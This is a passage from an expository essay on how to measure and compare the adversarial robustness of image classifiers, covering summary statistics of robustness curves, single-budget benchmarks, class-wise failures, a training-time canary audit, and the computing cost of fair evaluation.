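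The median has its own weakness, since a single image can change it sharply. R's median of 5/255 is the midpoint of a gap in which R has no images, so if one of the images at 9/255 fell to 1/255, the median would drop to 1/255. The median also gives little information about a model that scores close to 50% on the benchmark, because its median is then close to the benchmark budget by definition.

A lower percentile would better reflect the images on which a model is least robust. But the average robust CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard mislabels about an eighth of the clean images, which count as zero, so its 10th percentile is zero. An evaluator could compute the percentile over correctly labelled images only, although each model would then be judged on a different set.

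### Area up to a limit

Stopping the area at a chosen budget removes the reward for very large distances. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, also divide by the accuracy at the start of the range:

normalised area = area from ε₀ to ε₁ ÷ (accuracy at ε₀ × (ε₁ − ε₀))

A value of 1 means the attack never lowers the accuracy. Kunhardt and colleagues wanted to compare how fast accuracy fell on different datasets, regardless of where it started, because their networks reached about 99% clean accuracy on MNIST but only about 80% on CIFAR-10. They warn that the comparison doesn't work if one dataset has two classes and the other has ten, because guessing gives 50% accuracy on the first and 10% on the second.

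Normalising the area is a risky way to rank models on the same dataset because it can reward mistakes. Suppose R mislabelled its five fragile images before any attack. Its area up to 8/255 would fall from 4.5 to 4.0, but its normalised area would rise from 56% to 100%, since the five images it still got right would survive every attack in that range. R would overtake Q, which would stay at 67.5%, even though R had become worse at budgets below 1/255 and no better at any other.

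The upper limit is also a judgement. Kunhardt and colleagues call it an experimental choice and warn that too high a limit saturates the images. They chose 0.3, or about 77/255, which is more than twice the budget at which attacked CIFAR-10 images can resemble the wrong class. Some of their CIFAR-10 curves rise again at large budgets. True robust accuracy can't increase with the budget, so the rise must come from their attack, the single-step FGSM. A limit near the largest budget that leaves the pictures legible would be easier to defend, but someone would have to determine that budget.

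### The DOI and its pool

The DOI divides a model's area by the defence frontier's area, where the frontier takes the best distance in the pool for each image. This gives readers a scale, since a mean distance of 5.4/255 is hard to judge on its own. But the DOI ranks models in the same order as the mean distance, so it has the same weakness with large distances.

A model's DOI also depends on the other models in the pool. Adding S to a pool of Q and R lowers Q's DOI from 82% to 40% and R's from 76% to 37%, although neither model has changed. The gap between their scores shrinks from 6 points to 3.

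Q's DOI also depends on which images each model is sturdy on. The 82% figure assumes that R is sturdy on the same images as Q. If R were instead sturdy on the five images where Q is weakest, the frontier's mean distance would rise from 6.6 to 7.8 and Q's DOI would fall to 69%, even though both robustness curves would be unchanged.

Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the DOI depends on the pool, and have released a fixed reference pool so that new defences are measured against the same frontier. This makes results from different papers comparable. However, a much better model could eventually score above 100%, and the maintainers would then have to update the pool and recompute every DOI.

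### The case for a single budget

A fixed budget defines the threat before testing. Croce and colleagues say RobustBench differs from earlier attempts partly because its threat models are clearly defined and match those used in training. DEEPSEC, one of those attempts, was criticised for testing defences against threats they weren't trained for and for using excessively large perturbations.

Announcing the budget in advance also prevents developers from later choosing one that flatters their model. Q's developer would prefer to report the score at 4/255, and R's developer the score at 8/255. Developers could be just as selective with areas and averages, since someone has to choose their limits and weights.

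A single budget also suits the yes-or-no security question of whether an attacker who stays within it can make the classifier mislabel a given image. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, give two reasons to care about such images. An attacker might exploit them, which is the concern the fixed budget is designed for, and they suggest that neural networks are not robust.

But the answer is useful only if real attackers stay within the limit. Serban and colleagues point out that a machine can't distinguish a small perturbation from a large one. Early attacks on spam filters could change every character in an email. If no person will inspect the images, an attacker has little reason to keep the perturbation within 8/255.

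The curve is better suited to the second concern, which is how a network behaves in general. Liang and colleagues argue for measuring each image's distance because it adapts to the image and shows which images are hard for a model. They also argue that distances are more reliable. At a budget well above an image's distance, many perturbations succeed and different attacks find different ones, whereas the smallest distance is a single number. The reliability argument is weaker, because measuring robust accuracy requires only one successful perturbation per image, and it doesn't matter which one an attack finds.

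Reporting accuracy at two or three budgets, announced in advance, is a sensible compromise. At 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, Q scores 100%, 70% and 0%, while R scores 50% each time. These scores show most of what distinguishes the two models. They would not show whether one model's lead dropped and recovered between two of the budgets, but large leads rarely reverse twice over such short ranges. It is better to print the scores separately than to average them, because R has the higher average over 4/255 and 8/255, but Q has the higher average when 2/255 is included.

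Keeping a single budget makes sense for a benchmark that must produce one ranking, but its results should still include the rest of the curve so that readers with a different attacker in mind can make their own comparison.

### Which classes fail

Even the full curve is an average over images, so two models can have identical curves although one fails equally often on every class and the other fails mostly on one class, such as deer.

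Robust accuracy differs greatly between classes in adversarially trained models. *WAT* (2023) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with TRADES had 46% robust accuracy on average but only 23% on its worst class. Each CIFAR-10 class has 1,000 test images, so the sampling error on the 23% is under 3 percentage points either way. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023) found a CIFAR-100 class with a robust accuracy of zero. That class has only 100 test images, so its true robust accuracy could still be a few per cent.

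*Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) measured the gap between the best and worst classes on four datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10, another set of ten object classes.

| Dataset | Standard training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | 5.5 points | 37.1 points |
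| CIFAR-10 | 10.8 points | 52.8 points |
| STL-10 | 36.1 points | 51.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.0 points | 44.0 points |

The two columns differ in both the training and the test, so the table can't show that adversarial training causes the wider gaps. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) concludes that adversarial training does make the differences worse, even though every class has the same number of training images. But *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* found that an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network is also more robust on some classes than others, so some classes seem harder to defend whatever the training.

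Croce and colleagues compared accuracy by class across the robust CIFAR-10 models in their library. Accuracy on deer was much lower under L-infinity attacks than clean accuracy would suggest, but not under L2 attacks. They also divided the standard deviation of robust accuracy across classes by its average, and found that this ratio falls as the average rises. They conclude that more robust models treat classes more equally, but the ratio would fall even if the gaps between classes stayed the same. A standard deviation of 15 points gives a ratio of 0.30 when the average is 50%, and 0.21 when it is 70%.

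The benchmark score would not show that some training methods have noticeably larger accuracy differences between classes than others with a similar average of about 57%. One example is MART, which puts more weight on misclassified images.

A ranking by average can even penalise a developer for improving robust accuracy on the weakest classes. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* proposes a training method that makes this improvement but slightly lowers average robust accuracy. On a leaderboard where neighbouring models are a fraction of a point apart, that drop could move a model down several places.

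### Planting test cases in the training data

Another approach is to look for worst cases on purpose. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, borrow a method from privacy research, where auditors plant unusual records, called canaries, in the training data and check what the model does with them. Their main experiments use ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

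1. Train a reference model on the unaltered data.
2. For every training image that the reference model labels correctly, estimate how small an attack at 8/255 could make the gap between the correct class and the runner-up. The estimate is the logit gap minus the budget times the L1 norm of the gap's gradient.
3. Choose the 500 images with the lowest estimates, 1% of the training set, and replace their labels with the runner-up class. The images themselves stay the same.
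4. Train the defended model from scratch on the altered data.
5. Among the canaries that the new model gives the planted label, count how many an attack can push back to the true label.

The table shows the results at 8/255. The "ordinary images broken" column covers test images that the model labelled correctly without an attack.

| Training method | Robust accuracy | Ordinary images broken | Planted labels learned | Planted labels undone |
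| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD adversarial training | 51.3% | 36.8% | 67.4% | 91.1% |
| MART | 52.7% | 35.5% | 80.6% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 49.8% | 38.7% | 98.0% | 64.3% |

With PGD training, about 63% of correct answers on ordinary images survive the attack, compared with 9% of the planted answers. The attack had already undone 61% of the planted labels at a perturbation size of 4/255, half the benchmark budget. Jung and Szyller also note that the three methods have similar robust accuracies but very different results on the canaries, and conclude that the audit exposes weaknesses that standard evaluation misses.

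But the 9% comes from an attack that turns a planted wrong answer back into the right one, so it is not a worst-case robust accuracy, which would require an attack that makes right answers wrong. If a small perturbation returns the model to the right answer, its error is fragile, which is arguably a good thing.

Jung and Szyller's control experiment supports this reading. They matched each canary with an ordinary training image of the same class and a similar estimate, and left that image's label unchanged. The PGD-trained model mistook 119 of these 500 images for the runner-up class anyway, and the attack restored the true label on 118 of them. The mean perturbation was 2.8/255, compared with 3.9/255 for the canaries, so natural mistakes were even easier to undo than planted ones. Jung and Szyller accept that such vulnerable images already exist in the data and say that planting labels mainly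 makes the failure appear more often.

The last column does not reliably rank the defences either. In another experiment, Jung and Szyller planted ten copies of each canary instead of one. The model learned 60% of the false labels, up from 25%, but the share that the attack could undo fell from 66% to 36%. TRADES may therefore look strongest in the table only because it learned the false labels most firmly.

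They also audited two certified defences, which give each image a proven safe radius. With randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image, the average radius was 0.449 in Euclidean distance for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries. With CROWN-IBP, which trains a network on provable bounds, the L-infinity averages were 11.7/255 and 2.3/255. No attack succeeded within a proven radius. These results show that an average radius is a poor guide to the weakest cases, although the canaries' radii apply to their planted labels.

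The audit is a promising way to study what a training method does with difficult images, but it needs the training data and a new training run, so it can't be applied to a model that has only been downloaded. The retrained model also differs slightly from the original, and planting the canaries lowered the PGD model's clean accuracy by 3 points. A simpler way to find the worst cases in a published model is to sort its test images by measured distance and look at those with the smallest distances.

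### What a fair comparison would cost

Two models are comparable only if the evaluator uses the same images, attacks and number of queries for both. The table lists what else a report would need. Unless otherwise noted, the times are for one CIFAR-10 network, a WideResNet-28-10, on a single graphics processor.

| Item | Why a reader needs it | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean accuracy, training budget and training data | Separates clean mistakes from attack failures and shows what the model was trained for | Almost nothing |
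| AutoAttack score at the benchmark budget | Allows comparison with the leaderboard | 11.8 hours for 10,000 images |
| Minimal distance of each image | Gives the curve and all the other summaries | Perhaps one to three hours for 1,000 images |
| Results by class and lowest percentiles | Show where the failures are | Nothing extra |
| AutoAttack score in a second norm | Shows whether robustness carries over | 15.1 hours for L2 |
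| An attack designed for the defence | Catches gradient masking | A researcher's time, often the largest cost |
| Canary audit (optional) | Shows how training handles difficult images | Two training runs, about 2.8 hours in total for a ResNet-18 |

The times for AutoAttack come from Croce and colleagues, and those for the audit from Jung and Szyller, who used a much newer processor. The time for the distances is an estimate. AutoAttack needs about 6,200 queries per image on a model with this level of robustness, and Scionis and colleagues' ensembles use between 4,000 and 12,000. The compute needed varies a lot with the model. AutoAttack took only 1.6 hours to test a small ResNet-18 on 5,000 ImageNet images, partly because three quarters of the images fail and need no further attacks.

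The distances are the most useful single addition to the benchmark score for the computation they take. A file with one number per image and model would also let readers count the images on which two models disagree and judge whether a gap of half a point is more than chance. The same 1,000 images are enough to reveal large differences between curves, but each CIFAR-10 class would have only about 100 of them. A class score near 50% would then be uncertain by about 10 points either way, so a reliable comparison between classes needs the full test set, which takes ten times as much computation.
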